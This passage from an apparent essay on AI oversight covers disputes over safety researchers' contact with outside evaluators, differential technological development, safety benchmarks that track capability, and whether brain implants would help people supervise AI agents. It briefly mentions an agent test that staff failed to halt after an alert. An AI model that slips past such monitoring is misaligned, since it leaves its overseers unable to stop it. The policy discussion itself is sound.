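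Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

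Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared. Either way, the dispute matters for embedded evaluators. If a company alone decides what counts as sensitive and can dismiss people for misjudging it, cautious employees will tell evaluators less. An evaluator with full formal access may then never learn which documents to ask for. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators.

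Companies and evaluators could agree in writing on what staff may discuss with evaluators, and have someone outside the company review any dismissal involving such contact. Companies would still need to protect real secrets, since a leak about training methods could speed up capability development at rival companies when the aim is to slow it.

### Changing the order of development

In a 2002 paper on human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", in which societies delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. He doubted that people could prevent a dangerous technology indefinitely, but thought they could influence which technologies came first. In biology, for example, societies would promote vaccines, drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons.

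The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a tool for attacking computer networks will appear in 2028 and a defence against it in 2030. Delaying the tool by a year and developing the defence a year sooner would eliminate the two years without a defence, without permanently preventing either technology.

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors turned the idea into a guide for governments and research funders that distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology makes a risky technology less dangerous, a defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology itself, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For AI agents, a better monitor would be a safety technology, and automatic repair of software flaws would be a defensive one. A narrow program that predicts protein shapes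 could substitute for a general agent that runs a whole laboratory.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worried about letting a central authority decide which technologies are protective. In a 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which favours tools such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of them. In 2025 he added a centralised last resort in case defence was not enough. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could together cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

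Much AI safety work also makes models more capable. Training models on human preferences began partly as safety research, as a way to teach them goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the same method later that year, and its success intensified the AI race. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that others would soon have made models useful anyway, so the research sped up AI progress only a little.

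A new method helps if it shortens the lag between a dangerous capability and adequate oversight of it. If the method brings oversight forward by six months and the capability forward by two, the lag shrinks by four months. If it brings the capability forward by eight months instead, the lag grows by two. Researchers rarely know either number in advance. Some work clearly favors protection, such as securing model weights against theft. A tool that finds faults in code is harder to classify because it helps reviewers, attackers and anyone training a better programming agent.

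Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A developer can therefore report progress on "safety" just by building a more capable model. Funders who want to change the order of development would do better to ask whether a method improves safety in models of equal capability than to rely on the "safety" label.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small example of differential development, since it restricts capabilities research but lets safety researchers use the new model. It has the same weakness, because two researchers could do identical work on making an agent more reliable, and one could call it safety research while the other calls it capabilities research.

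### Brain implants as a way to keep up

Musk said he founded Neuralink because people needed to merge with AI to avoid being left behind. In Dubai in 2017, he argued that the bottleneck was bandwidth, especially output, since a person can take in a picture at a glance but has to reply by typing slowly on a phone. He suggested that a fast enough connection to the brain might help solve the problem of controlling AI.

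Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, which directly challenges this. An expert typist reaches that rate at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at roughly one bit each. In memory competitions, the fastest competitors memorise a shuffled pack of cards in about 13 seconds. The pack can be in $52!$ orders, which is about 226 bits, so they memorise some 17 bits a second. The eyes and other senses take in around a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly all of it before acting. Zheng and Meister conclude that a telephone would serve Musk about as well as a brain implant.

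The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the estimate in 2025, arguing that it leaves out the fast, unconscious processing the brain needs to control the body. Someone crossing rough ground continuously adjusts dozens of muscles, and a count of deliberate choices misses these adjustments. The figure also depends on what the researcher counts as a choice, and estimates for single tasks range from about 5 bits a second to about 50. Jiang acknowledges that people may also form thoughts faster than they can express them.

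These objections do little to support Musk's argument. Supervising AI consists mostly of deliberate judgments, which the estimate covers, and unconscious control of the legs doesn't help people review code. If people do think much faster than they can speak, an implant might reveal it, but no user has yet shown this.

The speed at which people can send commands doesn't limit their supervision of AI agents. An order to stop an agent takes one bit, which a person can send by pressing a button. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue in June 2026 could have stopped it quickly enough, but they misjudged what the alert meant. A faster link from brain to computer would not have corrected that mistake.

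Even if an implant made reviewers ten times as fast, a tenfold increase in the work to review would cancel the gain. That increase would take twelve months if the work grew in proportion to AI's time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months. Surgeons would also have to implant the devices in healthy reviewers, a use no regulator has approved, and collecting the safety evidence would take years.

An implant that also sent information into the brain could make supervision worse. People already tend to follow a machine's advice even when the gauges contradict it. A reviewer who experienced an AI's conclusions almost like their own thoughts would find it harder to notice that the conclusions came from the AI, and harder still to reject them. Consumer headsets have a more modest use and need no surgery. They can often detect drowsiness, so one could warn a tired reviewer to hand over to a colleague,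 provided that the employer could not keep the recordings.
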